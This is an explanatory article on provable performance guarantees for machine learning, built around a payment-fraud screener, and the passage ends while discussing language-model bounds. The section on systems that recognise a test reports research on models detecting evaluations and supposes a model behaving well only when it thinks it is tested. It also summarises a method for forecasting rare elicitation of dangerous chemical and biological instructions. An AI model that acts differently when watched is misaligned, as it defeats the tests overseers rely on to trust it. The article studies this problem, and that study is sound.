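# Long-run performance guarantees for machine learning systems: what can be proved and what it assumes

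## What a performance guarantee says and why it needs assumptions

A performance guarantee for a machine learning system is a proved bound on the system's errors or losses on data it has not yet seen. The proof starts from assumptions about where those data come from, and the bound holds whenever the assumptions do. Much of the mathematics comes from statistical learning theory, which began in Russia in the 1960s and became widely known in the 1990s through a classification method called the support vector machine (von Luxburg and Schölkopf, *Statistical Learning Theory*, 2008). Most of the rest comes from the theory of online learning, where data arrive one case at a time, and from the formal verification of software.

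Engineers can validate an aircraft's control system and guarantee an extremely low chance of failure. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that nobody can yet do the same for modern machine learning, so a deployed system may fail in a situation its developers never foresaw. Some guarantees can still be proved, sometimes with only a few thousand labelled examples. The difficulty is usually that their assumptions may hold on the day of the test but not a month later.

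### Loss, risk and a payment screener

Suppose a classifier screens one million card payments a year and labels each one fraudulent or genuine. Before deploying it, its owner tested it on 10,000 held-out payments, which played no part in its training, and counted 100 errors. How many errors can the owner expect next year?

The *loss* is the penalty for one output, here 0 for a correct label and 1 for a wrong one. A bank might prefer to assign a larger loss to a missed fraud than to a blocked customer, and any scale between 0 and 1 will do. The *risk* is the expected loss on a new case, R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], where f is the screener, X a payment, Y its true label and ℓ the loss, and the expectation is over the distribution P from which payments come. With a loss of 0 or 1, the risk is the probability that the screener gets the next payment wrong. Nobody can compute it, because nobody knows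 P. The test estimates it at 1%, and if that were exactly right, the owner should expect about 10,000 errors in the year.

A different set of 10,000 payments would have produced a different count, so a guarantee based on a test also has a *failure probability*, written δ. Bach (2022), in *Formal guarantees in machine learning, statistics, and optimization*, gives the typical form, in which, with probability at least 1 − δ, the risk is no larger than the average loss on the test cases plus a margin that shrinks as the number of cases grows. The probability refers to the draw of the test set, so at δ = 5%, an owner who repeated the test many times with fresh payments would get a false bound at most one time in twenty. A small δ does not mean a small risk, because a test can also show with high confidence that a screener is wrong half the time.

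### The four parts of a guarantee

A bound of 1% means little until we know which quantity it limits, who or what chooses the cases, how long the bound holds and what standard the system is compared with.

The cases may be drawn at random, as when payments arrive from a large population of ordinary customers. Foster and Rakhlin (2023), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*, list the other possibilities: a process that changes over time, perhaps adversarially, or one that responds to what the learner does. Theorists distinguish two kinds of adversary. An *oblivious adversary* fixes the data in advance, like a fraudster who writes out a thousand payment attempts the night before and submits them all regardless of the results. An *adaptive adversary* chooses each case after seeing the system's earlier outputs, like a fraudster who drops whatever the screener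 declined and tries variations on whatever it let through. The distinction matters only for systems that randomize. As *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) explains, an adversary who knows a deterministic algorithm can work out all its responses beforehand, so watching it run reveals nothing new. If the screener sends a random 2% of payments to manual review, the adversary can find out which ones only by watching.

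A bound may limit the loss on one case, the average over many, the total over a period, or the worst case, and a system can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. Suppose the screener's risk is exactly 1%, and one small group of merchants accounts for 1% of payments. The screener could misjudge every payment to those merchants and none to anyone else, so the average would be correct but useless to them. The same average is also compatible with very different yearly totals. If errors occur independently at a rate of 1%, a million payments a year will bring about 10,000 errors, give or take a couple of hundred. A system that works perfectly for ninety-nine years and fails on every payment in the hundredth has the same average over the century, but no bound below one million errors holds for every year. *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) makes a similar distinction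 for safety: formal verification can give worst-case guarantees, while probabilistic guarantees are more feasible for complex systems but may miss rare events.

Von Luxburg and Schölkopf note that the standard theory contains no time parameter. It assumes that the distribution never changes, so a bound that holds in January also holds in December and ten years later. Jin and Lee (2025), in *Position*, object that developers validate robustness once, on static benchmarks before deployment, while attackers and users go on changing. This is a good objection to relying on the assumption in such settings, but it does not make the theorems false. Other guarantees have an explicit horizon, such as the next million payments, or hold at all times simultaneously.

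A performance guarantee can compare a system with perfection or with a lower standard. Bach separates bounds on the risk itself from bounds on the *excess risk*, the amount by which the risk exceeds that of the best possible predictor. Even the best predictor usually makes errors. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf give the example of guessing a person's sex from height: if 60% of people who are 1.70 metres tall were men, every rule would be wrong at least 40% of the time at that height. Payment screening has the same problem when a thief buys exactly what the card's owner would have bought. If the best possible screener errs on 0.8% of payments, one that errs on 1% has an excess risk of 0.2 percentage points. For arbitrary sequences of data, the bound usually limits *regret*, the learner's total loss minus that of the best fixed rule in some comparison class on the same data.

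The same screener could carry guarantees as different as these:

| Guarantee | Who or what chooses the payments | Quantity under the bound | Duration | Standard of comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The risk is below a stated rate | Chance, from one fixed distribution | Average | As long as the distribution stays fixed | No errors |
| No change of less than one euro in the amount flips the decision on this payment | An opponent, within that limit | Worst case around one payment | As long as the model stays the same | The decision on the original payment |
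| The errors exceed those of the best of 50 fixed rules by at most a stated number | Anyone | Total | A stated number of payments | The best of the 50 rules |

### Assumptions from strongest to weakest

The strongest assumption in common use is that the data are *i.i.d.* (independent and identically distributed), meaning that each case is drawn separately from the same unchanging distribution. That distribution can be anything. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf consider independence a safe assumption for handwritten digits from many different writers, but badly wrong for drug discovery, where chemists choose by hand which compounds to test. Card payments probably fall somewhere in between, because a thief with a stolen number tends to try it several times within the hour, so one fraud makes another more likely.

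*Exchangeable* data satisfy a weaker condition, that every ordering of them is equally likely. Cards drawn from a shuffled deck are exchangeable but not independent, since an ace on the first draw makes an ace on the second less likely. Exchangeability is enough for some guarantees, including those on *coverage*, the frequency with which a set of candidate answers contains the true one. Data with a trend are not exchangeable. If fraud grows through the year, swapping December's payments with January's produces a less likely ordering.

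The next assumption allows *distribution shift*, in which the deployment data follow a different distribution from the training or test data, but limits how much they can differ. In *covariate shift*, only the frequencies of the inputs change. For example, August brings more purchases from abroad, but a foreign purchase of a given kind is as likely to be fraudulent as before. In *concept shift*, the correct answer for a given input changes, as when a run of small online purchases, once harmless, becomes a sign that a gang is checking which stolen cards still work. Somebody has to supply the limit, because data from before the change cannot establish it.

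A guarantee can also drop the assumption of a distribution and allow an arbitrary sequence. *Online Learning and Online Convex Optimization* (Shalev-Shwartz, 2011) allows sequences that are deterministic, random, or adversarially adaptive to the learner's behaviour, as in its example of spam filtering.

An environment that reacts raises a further difficulty, because the system's actions partly determine which data exist. Foster and Rakhlin give the example of a doctor who observes the effects of only the treatments she prescribes. Likewise, a screener that declines a payment may never receive data on whether it was genuine, and customers whose payments it declines too often may switch to another card. A different screener would have received different payments, so comparing the two on the same data no longer measures what the alternative would have achieved.

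The weakest assumption in this order allows permanent mistakes, after which no later action can restore the performance that was possible before. Most learning methods depend on being able to make a mistake, observe the result and do better next time.

The order is only approximate. A system can make permanent mistakes in an environment that otherwise never changes, and a large shift between two fixed distributions can do more damage than a weak opponent.

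### Why some assumption is unavoidable

Suppose that after the screener labels a payment, somebody tosses a fair coin to decide whether the payment was fraudulent. The coin is independent of the information the screener used, so the label is wrong with probability one half, whatever the screener's design, training data or computing power. Over a million payments, the expected number of errors is 500,000, with a standard deviation of 500. Any theorem that guarantees a substantially lower expected total must therefore assume that outcomes are not decided this way. *Online Learning* (2011) uses random labels of +1 and −1 in the same way to prove lower bounds on what any learner can achieve. An opponent can cause more errors than a coin. Shalev-Shwartz describes one who asks the same question in every round, waits for the learner's answer and then declares the opposite answer correct, so the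 learner is wrong every time.

The data in the coin-flip world can still be i.i.d., in which case a held-out test correctly gives an error rate near 50%. Independent draws from a fixed distribution are enough to measure the error of a finished predictor, but not to guarantee, before anyone has seen the data, that training will produce a good one. Bach distinguishes the two as guarantees for a prediction function and guarantees for a training algorithm.

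Every learning algorithm does badly on some task on which another algorithm would do well, a result known as the *no-free-lunch theorem*. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf state a sharp version: for any sample size and any classification method, there is a distribution on which a perfect classifier exists but the method's expected risk is arbitrarily close to one half. A finite sample reveals only the labels of the inputs in it, and without further assumptions all other labels could be anything.

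*The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) gives a small example. Each morning for three days, a learner predicts whether breakfast will be tasty, knowing only how the earlier breakfasts turned out. There are eight possible sequences of outcomes. Every deterministic prediction method, sensible or absurd, makes no errors in one sequence, one error in three sequences, two errors in another three, and three errors in the last. Its average error rate over the eight sequences is therefore one half.

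David Wolpert, who proved early versions of the no-free-lunch theorem in the 1990s, concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. This average gives every possible world equal weight, which is odd. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) points out that after a thousand years of blue skies, equal weighting would make a green sky tomorrow as likely as a blue one. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reject the equal weighting as unjustified and keep only the claim that no algorithm working from data alone succeeds wherever some other algorithm would. That reading seems right, and it still allows performance guarantees. An algorithm that also takes a model as input, meaning a restricted set of candidate rules, can have a guarantee relative to the best rule in the set, with the choice of set as the assumption.

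An assumption can also be true but too weak to help. Suppose we assume only that the best predictor changes gradually as the inputs change. Bach's lower bound shows that reaching an excess risk of ε can then take on the order of (1/ε)^(d/2 + 1) examples when each input consists of d numbers. For ε = 0.1, that is about a million examples with ten numbers per input and a hundred billion with twenty, up to a constant factor. A payment record can easily contain twenty numbers. Assuming more smoothness would reduce these figures, but it is hard to tell from the data how smooth the best predictor is.

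### Random inputs and chosen inputs

Suppose a model fails on 0.1% of typical inputs. If inputs are sampled at random, its risk is 0.1%, and it fails about 1,000 times in a million inputs. If an opponent picks the inputs instead, can submit one failing input a million times, and the model stays the same, it fails a million times. The 0.1% figure is still accurate, but it measures the share of typical inputs on which the model fails, and an opponent has no reason to send typical inputs.

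The opponent must first find a failing input, which is easy at this rate because 3,000 random attempts have about a 95% chance of finding at least one. Rarer failures are harder to find by guessing, but the owner's tests are also more likely to miss them. If the model failed on one typical input in a million, a test of 10,000 inputs would contain no failures 99% of the time. *Targeted search shows that random-device testing underestimates worst-case error* (2026) reports such a gap between random testing and worst-case error in a simulated neural operator, a network that maps one function to another.

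Opponents seldom search blindly for inputs that make a model fail, and many trained networks fail on inputs very close to ones they handle correctly. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of networks with provable robustness, describes *adversarial examples*, which are changes to an input that are too small for a person to see or hear but still change the network's output. The review calls these changes attacks for brevity, but notes that its analysis does not require intent. A worn sensor or an odd coincidence could in principle produce the same input. A proof that a model never fails on any input in a given set holds however those inputs arise.

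## Guarantees from a held-out test

The simplest performance guarantee comes from counting a finished system's errors on held-out cases. The payment screener's test gave a measured risk of 1%, and the guarantee bounds how far the true risk is likely to be from that.

### The margin around a measured risk

In 1963 the statistician Wassily Hoeffding proved a bound that answers this question without any knowledge of the distribution, provided that the test cases are i.i.d. and every loss lies between 0 and 1. Write R for the true risk and R̂ for the average loss on n test cases. For any positive number λ, the probability that R̂ exceeds R by t or more is at most the expected value of e^(λn(R̂ − R − t)), because that quantity is never negative and is at least 1 whenever the excess occurs. Since the cases are independent, the expectation splits into a product with one factor per case. Hoeffding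 showed that each case contributes at most e^(λ²/8) before we account for t, so the whole probability is at most e^(nλ²/8 − nλt). Choosing λ = 4t makes this as small as possible, namely e^(−2nt²). The same argument works for a measured risk that is too low, which doubles the total:

P(|R̂ − R| ≥ t) ≤ 2e^(−2nt²)

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for t shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true risk lies within √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)) of the measured risk.

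For 10,000 payments and δ = 0.05, the margin is 1.4 percentage points, so the screener's risk is at most about 2.4%. The owner should expect at most about 24,000 errors in a year of one million payments. The calculation does not depend on how the screener works, so it applies equally to ten hand-written rules and a network with a billion parameters.

Hoeffding's margin is wide because it allows for the most variable losses possible, those of a system that is wrong half the time. A system that is wrong 1% of the time has losses with about one twenty-fifth of that variance. When every loss is 0 or 1, the number of errors follows a binomial distribution, and the owner can use that distribution to calculate a much narrower interval from the same test. The upper limit is the risk at which a test would have only a 2.5% chance of producing 100 errors or fewer, and the lower limit is the risk at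 which it would have only a 2.5% chance of producing 100 or more. This exact interval, called the Clopper–Pearson interval, runs from about 0.8% to 1.2%, or roughly 8,100 to 12,150 expected errors a year. Hoeffding's bound is still useful when losses are graded, for example when the bank scores each output by the money it cost.

Both margins shrink in proportion to 1/√n, so halving them takes four times as many cases. For a margin of 0.1 percentage points, the owner would need about 1.8 million labelled payments under Hoeffding's bound, or about 38,000 under the binomial calculation if the risk is near 1%.

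### When the test finds no failures

Suppose the owner also worries about a rarer and more expensive failure, such as blocking every card from one bank, that never occurs in the test. If the failure has probability p per case, the chance of seeing none in n independent cases is (1 − p)^n. This drops to 5% when p is about 3/n, because e^(−3) is about 0.05. So after n cases without a failure, 3/n is a 95% upper bound on the failure rate. This is known as the *rule of three*. A single failure would raise the bound to about 4.7/n.

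Zero failures in 10,000 cases therefore leaves a rate of 0.03% possible, which is 300 failures a year at one million decisions.

For a serious failure, the owner may care less about the rate than about whether it ever happens. If each decision fails with probability p, the chance of at least one failure in N independent decisions is 1 − (1 − p)^N, or approximately 1 − e^(−pN). A one-in-a-million failure therefore has a 63% chance of occurring at least once in a million independent decisions. If decisions are not independent, failures may cluster, and the chance of at least one can be lower than this formula gives. That chance is at most pN for any form of dependence.

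Combining the two calculations shows how quickly the required testing grows:

| Failures expected in a million decisions | Chance of at least one, if independent | Failure-free test cases needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | Almost certain | 10,000 |
| 10 | Over 99.9% | 300,000 |
| 1 | 63% | 3 million |
| 0.1 | 10% | 30 million |
| 0.01 | 1% | 300 million |

To be 95% confident that the chance of a failure in one year is at most 1%, the owner would have to test the screener on 300 years of payments.

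### Why testing alone cannot show very low rates

Aircraft engineers faced this problem long before machine learning researchers did. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, explain that a catastrophic failure must be so unlikely that nobody expects one in the whole operational life of an aircraft type. That life spans 10⁸ to 10⁹ flights, which implies a failure rate of about 10⁻⁹ per hour. Testing for 10⁹ hours would take around 115,000 years, or more than a century with 1,000 copies running in parallel.

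Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini argued in 1993 that if all we know about a system is that it has run for t hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another t hours without failing is only about one half. One way to get this number is to treat every constant failure rate λ as equally plausible at the start. The chance of surviving t hours is e^(−λt), and integrating over all rates gives 1/t for the first t hours and 1/(2t) for 2t hours, a ratio of one half. By the rule of three, 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most 10⁻⁹ per hour would take three billion failure-free hours.

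Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA reached a similar conclusion in the same year, and showed that running several separately written programs and letting them vote does not avoid the problem. Such a system fails only when most of the programs fail together. If each program fails once in 100,000 hours, the calculated rate of joint failures is tiny. But the calculation assumes that the programs fail independently, and confirming this to the required precision would take as much testing as confirming the system's failure rate directly.

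Aircraft can still be certified, according to Bloomfield and Rushby, because engineers also examine the design and its construction until they are confident that it contains few or no faults. If they are 95% confident that there are none, n failure-free hours support a prediction of roughly another 10n. For a system about which we know nothing, n failure-free hours give only an even chance of another n. A new aircraft type might need assurance for only 10⁵ hours in its first year, because few copies are flying, and 10⁴ hours of testing would be enough for that. The first year's experience then supports a prediction for the second, and so on. Early passengers bear more risk per flight than later ones, as the safety engineer Philip Koopman has objected, but Bloomfield and Rushby think the early risk is still acceptable when the prior confidence is justified.

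Machine learning lacks this prior confidence. Bloomfield and Rushby think the understanding needed to justify it is infeasible at present, because developers arrive at a learned system's behaviour by experimenting on training examples, and its internal workings are opaque. If they are right, any guarantee for a learned component on its own has to come from the test alone, and the numbers in the table above apply.

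### Driverless cars

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, an American research organisation, applied the same arithmetic to driverless cars. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. By the rule of three, driverless cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their rate was no higher. Estimating a rate of that size to within 20% would require about 96 deaths, and so 8.8 billion miles, because the relative error of a count is inversely proportional to its square root.

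Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. That is close to the shorter of these two distances, both of which looked out of reach at the time. It doesn't settle Kalra and Paddock's question, because their 275 million miles must contain no deaths and their rate covers all American roads, while Waymo's comparison covers surface streets in five metropolitan areas. Waymo has said that it doesn't list fatal crashes separately because it has too few miles for a statistically significant comparison. According to *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*, from the French technology site Clubic, this was still the case at 271.3 million miles.

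The evidence is much stronger for more common crashes. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance, or about 3 crashes instead of 58. The exact 95% confidence interval for a count of 3 runs from 0.6 to 8.8. Even the upper end is 85% below the human benchmark, if we treat that benchmark as exact. The sample is large enough for this conclusion because human drivers have such crashes fairly often and the difference is so large.

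The benchmark involves some judgement. Waymo adjusts it to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and raises the human count of injury crashes because an estimated 32% of them are never reported to the police. Without the second correction, the 82% reduction that Waymo reports for all injury crashes would still be about three quarters. Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund, separately studied about 50 million driverless miles. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* reports 68% fewer police-reportable crashes and 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers have. The results differed by city, with 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco, and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small.

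This record can't easily be treated as i.i.d. test cases of a single finished system. Waymo pools miles driven by many versions of its software, arguing that this is normal in vehicle safety research and that splitting the data would reduce statistical power. Pooling is reasonable for estimating how the service has affected road safety so far. A guarantee for next year also requires assuming that new versions are at least as safe as the ones that produced the record, and that new cities resemble the old ones. *Rise of the machines*, the IIHS paper behind these figures, limits its results to the vehicles it studied.

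### Extrapolating to failures nobody has seen

A developer who cannot test enough cases may be able to learn more from each one. A language model's output is partly random, so the same query can produce a refusal ninety-nine times and dangerous instructions once. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call the chance that a query produces a given behaviour its *elicitation probability*. A developer can estimate it by sampling many outputs, or calculate it from the model's probabilities if the behaviour is one specific output. Two queries that both produced refusals in an ordinary test may turn out to have elicitation probabilities of one in a thousand and one in a billion.

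To make forecasts about the most dangerous queries, Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. They assume that the upper tail of the scores behaves like that of a Gumbel distribution, one of the three shapes that extreme-value theory allows for the largest values in big samples. Under this assumption, the logarithm of the share of queries scoring above ψ is approximately a straight line, aψ + b, far enough into the tail. They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the evaluation and extend it. To find the score that one query in n exceeds, they solve ln(1/n) = aψ + b for ψ.

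This makes −ln p a power of n, so every tenfold increase in queries multiplies −ln p by the same factor. Suppose the worst of 100 queries has an elicitation probability of e^(−10), about 1 in 22,000, and the worst of 1,000 has e^(−5), or 0.7%. Here −ln p halves from 10 to 5, so the forecast is e^(−2.5), or 8%, for the worst of 10,000 queries and 29% for the worst of 100,000. An ordinary test of 1,000 queries with one output each would probably have found nothing.

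Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, or a factor of about 50, so some errors must have been very large. A simpler method, which fitted a normal distribution to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 on the same scale and underestimated the danger 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the Gumbel method. In a smaller, more realistic experiment, which sampled whole answers and checked them for a telltale keyword, 75% of the forecasts were right about whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

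If query i has elicitation probability pᵢ, the chance that at least one of n queries succeeds is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). This is the earlier lifetime calculation with a different probability for each query. Jones and colleagues found that this chance could be high even when each pᵢ was low.

These forecasts are useful, but they aren't performance guarantees, because no δ bounds the chance that a forecast is too low. They assume that the line stays straight in a part of the distribution that the evaluation never reached, and ten points are little evidence for that. The experiments covered deployments at most a thousand times larger than the evaluation, drawn from the same distribution, and no adversary adapted queries to the model's answers. The rule of three assumes only that queries are i.i.d., with no assumption about the tail, but after 1,000 failure-free queries it allows up to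 300 failures in the next 100,000. The forecasts are more precise but may be wrong by a factor of 50.

### Using the same test twice

Hoeffding's bound applies to a system that was finished before anyone looked at the test results. Often the owner tests several screeners and deploys the one with the fewest errors, but its low error count may be partly luck. If the owner fixed all k candidates before the test, the bound can be adjusted by allowing each candidate a failure probability of δ/k. The chance that any of the k bounds is false is then at most δ, and the margin becomes √(ln(2k/δ)/(2n)). With 10,000 payments, the margin grows from 1.4 percentage points for one screener to 2.0 for a hundred and only 3.0 for a million.

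These margins can fail when test results influence what the owner builds next. In the coin-flip world, every screener is wrong half the time. Suppose the owner writes a thousand rules that label payments at random and scores each one on the same 10,000 test payments. Some score slightly above 50% by luck, and the owner reverses the labels given by all the others. The owner then combines the thousand rules by majority vote. Each rule's advantage on the test payments averages only about 0.4 percentage points, but the vote accumulates these advantages and gets about 60% of the test payments right. On new payments it gets 50% right, which is far outside a 1.4-point margin around the measured figure. It is also far outside the 2.3-point margin for a thousand fixed candidates, which doesn't cover the vote because the vote was not one of the thousand.

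The owner could count every vote that the test might have led to. There are 2^1000 ways to reverse some of the rules, so the formula gives a margin of about 19 points. That covers the error but is too wide to be much use. Bounds computed from the training data instead of a held-out set have the same problem on a larger scale, because training searches a vast number of possible systems.

Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed a better method in *The reusable holdout* (2015). The owner never sees the test set, but can submit questions to an algorithm, such as how accurate a new screener is. The algorithm compares the screener's accuracy on the training data with its accuracy on the test data. If the two are close, it returns the training figure, which reveals very little about the test set. If they differ, it returns the test figure with random noise added. The noise limits how much any one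 test payment can affect the answers, a property called *differential privacy*, and so stops the owner from gradually fitting the screener to the test payments. The number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the test set, as long as the two figures differ on only a limited number of them. The guarantee holds only if the owner uses the algorithm every time and never looks at the raw test data.

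### Systems that can recognise a test

A test also has to resemble real use. Bloomfield and Rushby list what this requires, even for a modest failure rate: the tests must be a random sample of real operating conditions, the test equipment must reproduce the real environment, somebody must judge every result correctly, and nothing relevant may change over time. Unlike an ordinary payment screener, a language model may also be able to detect a test from the wording of a task and respond differently.

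*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 language models can tell evaluations from ordinary use. The researchers assembled 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from ordinary use, and asked each model up to five questions about the origin of each transcript. A transcript's score was the share of the model's answers that pointed to an evaluation. They then calculated each model's AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen evaluation transcript scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one, counting ties as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. The models ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model in each company's family did best.

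This is accurate enough to undermine a test if a model used it. An AUROC of 0.89 implies that, at some cut-off, the share of evaluation transcripts the model flagged as tests would be at least 53 percentage points higher than the share of ordinary ones. If the model behaved well whenever it flagged a test and badly otherwise, its failure rate would be at least 53 points higher in use than in testing. Collecting more test cases would narrow the margin of error around the measured failure rate but would not reveal this difference.

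Li and colleagues did not find that models do this. They measured what models could notice when asked directly, and regard the result as an upper limit on what models would notice unprompted, assuming the models answered honestly. The scores also depended on which model wrote the transcript. Among ordinary transcripts, this explained 11% of the variation in scores, and every judge rated those from Anthropic's Claude models as more like real use.

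Other evidence suggests that models sometimes recognise tests unprompted and that this can affect their behaviour. Li and colleagues cite the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, which saw Claude 3.7 Sonnet reason about being evaluated in up to a third of its runs on tests for scheming. They also cite several experiments in which researchers changed models' safety-relevant behaviour by altering the internal signals associated with recognising a test. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), one outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model mentioned being tested so often that the evaluator thought the results unreliable. I.i.d. test cases would not have resolved the evaluator's doubt about whether the tests and real use came from the same distribution.

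A developer can try to remove the cues by building tests from real conversations. In 2025, researchers at OpenAI proposed deleting the last response from a recorded conversation and having the new model write a replacement. Li and colleagues replaced up to nine of the final messages this way, but the differences between conversations started by different model families remained. Checking live traffic after release avoids the problem of artificial tests, although an owner who checks repeatedly needs bounds that account for every check.

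## Guarantees computed from the training data

Labelling payments can be expensive, because somebody has to find out whether each one was fraudulent. An owner with few labelled payments may want to train on all of them and keep none for a test. The owner can then measure the error rate only on the training data, and it can be very different from the error rate on new payments. For example, a lookup table that stores every training payment with its label and calls every other payment genuine has zero training error, but it misses every new fraud that isn't an exact copy of an old one.

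Hoeffding's bound doesn't apply to the table, because the owner measured its error on the same payments used to build it. The majority vote fitted to a test set failed for the same reason. A valid bound needs a wider margin to account for all the models that training could have produced.

### Counting the possible models

Suppose training picks one screener from a class of N, and the owner fixed the class before seeing the data. As with several screeners scored on one test, a failure probability of δ/N for each member makes the bound hold for all of them at once. With probability at least 1 − δ, every screener in the class satisfies

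R ≤ R̂ + √((ln N + ln(1/δ))/(2n))

This includes the version that training picked, whatever the training method. The margin depends on N only through its logarithm, so the class can be very large. A screener with 1,000 on/off settings has 2^1000 versions, but with a million training payments the margin is only 1.9 percentage points. But a class that contains every possible lookup table has at least 2^n members, so its margin is at least 59 points however many payments the owner collects.

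Many classes contain infinitely many rules. For example, a rule that flags every payment above some amount has infinitely many possible thresholds, but on n payments of different amounts it can produce only n + 1 different labellings. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis showed around 1970 that a bound can depend on the number of labellings instead of the number of rules. Their proof compares the training error with the error on an imaginary second sample of the same size, so only the labellings of the 2n payments in the two samples matter.

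The *VC dimension* of a class, named after them, is the largest number d for which its rules can label some set of d cases in all 2^d possible ways. For the threshold rule it is 1, since no threshold flags the smaller of two payments and passes the larger. Once n exceeds d, the class can produce at most (en/d)^d labellings of n cases, which is far fewer than 2^n when n is large. One common form of the resulting bound is

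R ≤ R̂ + √(2d ln(en/d)/n) + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n))

A screener that computes a weighted sum of 20 numbers and compares it with a cut-off has a VC dimension of 21. With a million training payments, its risk is at most 2.3 percentage points above its training error. Guarantees for arbitrary sequences of data require a stricter measure, the Littlestone dimension.

### Why the classical bounds failed for neural networks

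The VC dimension of common neural networks grows at least in proportion to the number of weights, and many networks have more weights than training cases. The bound is then *vacuous*, meaning true but uninformative. For example, it may guarantee only that the error rate is at most 100%.

Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed in 2016 that no bound that depends only on the class of networks and the number of training cases can explain why a trained network does well on new images. They trained standard networks on 50,000 images in ten categories after replacing the labels with random ones. The networks still reached a training error of zero, while their error on new images was necessarily about 90%. Such a bound must also hold for random labels, so it must allow a gap of about 90 points between training error and error on new images, even for a network trained on the real labels. A bound that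 explains the smaller gap with real labels must also depend on which network training produces.

One response is to count only the networks that training tends to find. Vaishnavh Nagarajan and Zico Kolter showed in 2019 that this can still fail to give a useful bound. In their examples, training produces a classifier with low risk, but for almost every training set, that classifier gets nearly everything wrong on some other typical sample from the same distribution. Any bound on the gap between risk and measured error that covers all these classifiers and samples at once must therefore be close to 100 percentage points.

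### Charging by description length

The bound for a finite class also holds when the models have unequal shares of the failure probability, as long as the owner fixes the shares before seeing the data and they add up to at most δ. If model h has the share P(h)δ, then ln(1/P(h)) replaces ln N in its margin. Training may still pick any model, but those with larger shares have narrower margins.

*PAC-Bayes* theory, which David McAllester and others developed in the late 1990s, extends this idea to systems that draw a model at random for each prediction. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct".) The owner chooses a distribution P over models before seeing the data, and training produces another distribution, Q. Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, give a standard version of the theorem. For a loss between 0 and 1 and i.i.d. data, with probability at least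 1 − δ, every Q satisfies

R(Q) ≤ R̂(Q) + √((KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ))/(2n))

R(Q) and R̂(Q) are the risk and the training error, averaged over models h drawn from Q. KL(Q‖P), the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, is the average of ln(Q(h)/P(h)) over the same models. It is zero when Q equals P and grows as training moves Q away from P. Although P is called a prior, it need not be a correct belief. The bound still holds if P is a bad choice, but it is looser.

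The proof begins with a single model fixed in advance, for which the expected value of e^(2n(R̂ − R)²) over possible training sets is at most 2√n. This limit still holds after averaging over models drawn from P, because P doesn't depend on the data. The average over P therefore exceeds 2√n/δ with probability at most δ. For any quantity, the average under Q is at most KL(Q‖P) plus the logarithm of the average of its exponential under P. Applying this inequality to 2n(R̂ − R)² shows that its average under Q is at most KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ), with probability at least 1 − δ. Dividing by 2n and taking the square root gives the bound.

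When Q always picks the same model h, the divergence is ln(1/P(h)). Suppose the owner has agreed on a file format in which no complete file is the beginning of another. P can then assign each file of L bits the probability 2^(−L) without the total exceeding 1, so a model stored in L bits has a divergence of at most L ln 2, or about 0.69L. The divergence is therefore roughly the length of the model's description, so a model that compresses well gets a tighter bound.

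Suppose a screener compresses to one million bits (125 kilobytes) after training on ten million i.i.d. payments. Its divergence is about 693,000, and at δ = 0.05 the logarithmic term adds only 12. Dividing the sum by 20 million and taking the square root gives a gap of at most 18.6 percentage points, so a screener with a training error of 1% would have a risk of at most 19.6%. The bound on the gap scales roughly with the square root of the number of bits per training case, so halving it takes a quarter of the bits or four times the data. With a million weights stored at 32 bits each, the bound would exceed 100 points.

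Like Hoeffding's bound, this formula gives a looser bound than necessary when errors are rare. A version that uses the exact binomial distribution would bound the same screener's risk at 9.8%.

A text prompt can also have a description length. In *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025) left a language model unchanged and searched only for a good instruction for detecting hate speech. Their P was the probability that a language model gives to the instruction after a short text introducing the task. The prompt "Is this hate speech?" had a divergence of 17.4. With 160 labelled comments, they report an error bound of 46.8% at δ = 0.1, compared with an error of 11.2% on test data. A longer prompt, optimised for accuracy alone, had a divergence of 83.3. Its bound would have been 95% with the same number of comments, although its test error was 14.1%.

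### Loss per token

Sanae Lotfi and colleagues published the first non-vacuous bounds for pretrained language models in 2024. A language model predicts the next token, a word or part of a word, and its usual loss is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. This loss has no upper limit, so Lotfi and colleagues capped it by mixing a little of the uniform distribution into every prediction, which keeps p away from zero. They also restricted training to a small number of adjustable directions, which made the models compressible enough to yield bounds for networks with up to 849 million parameters.

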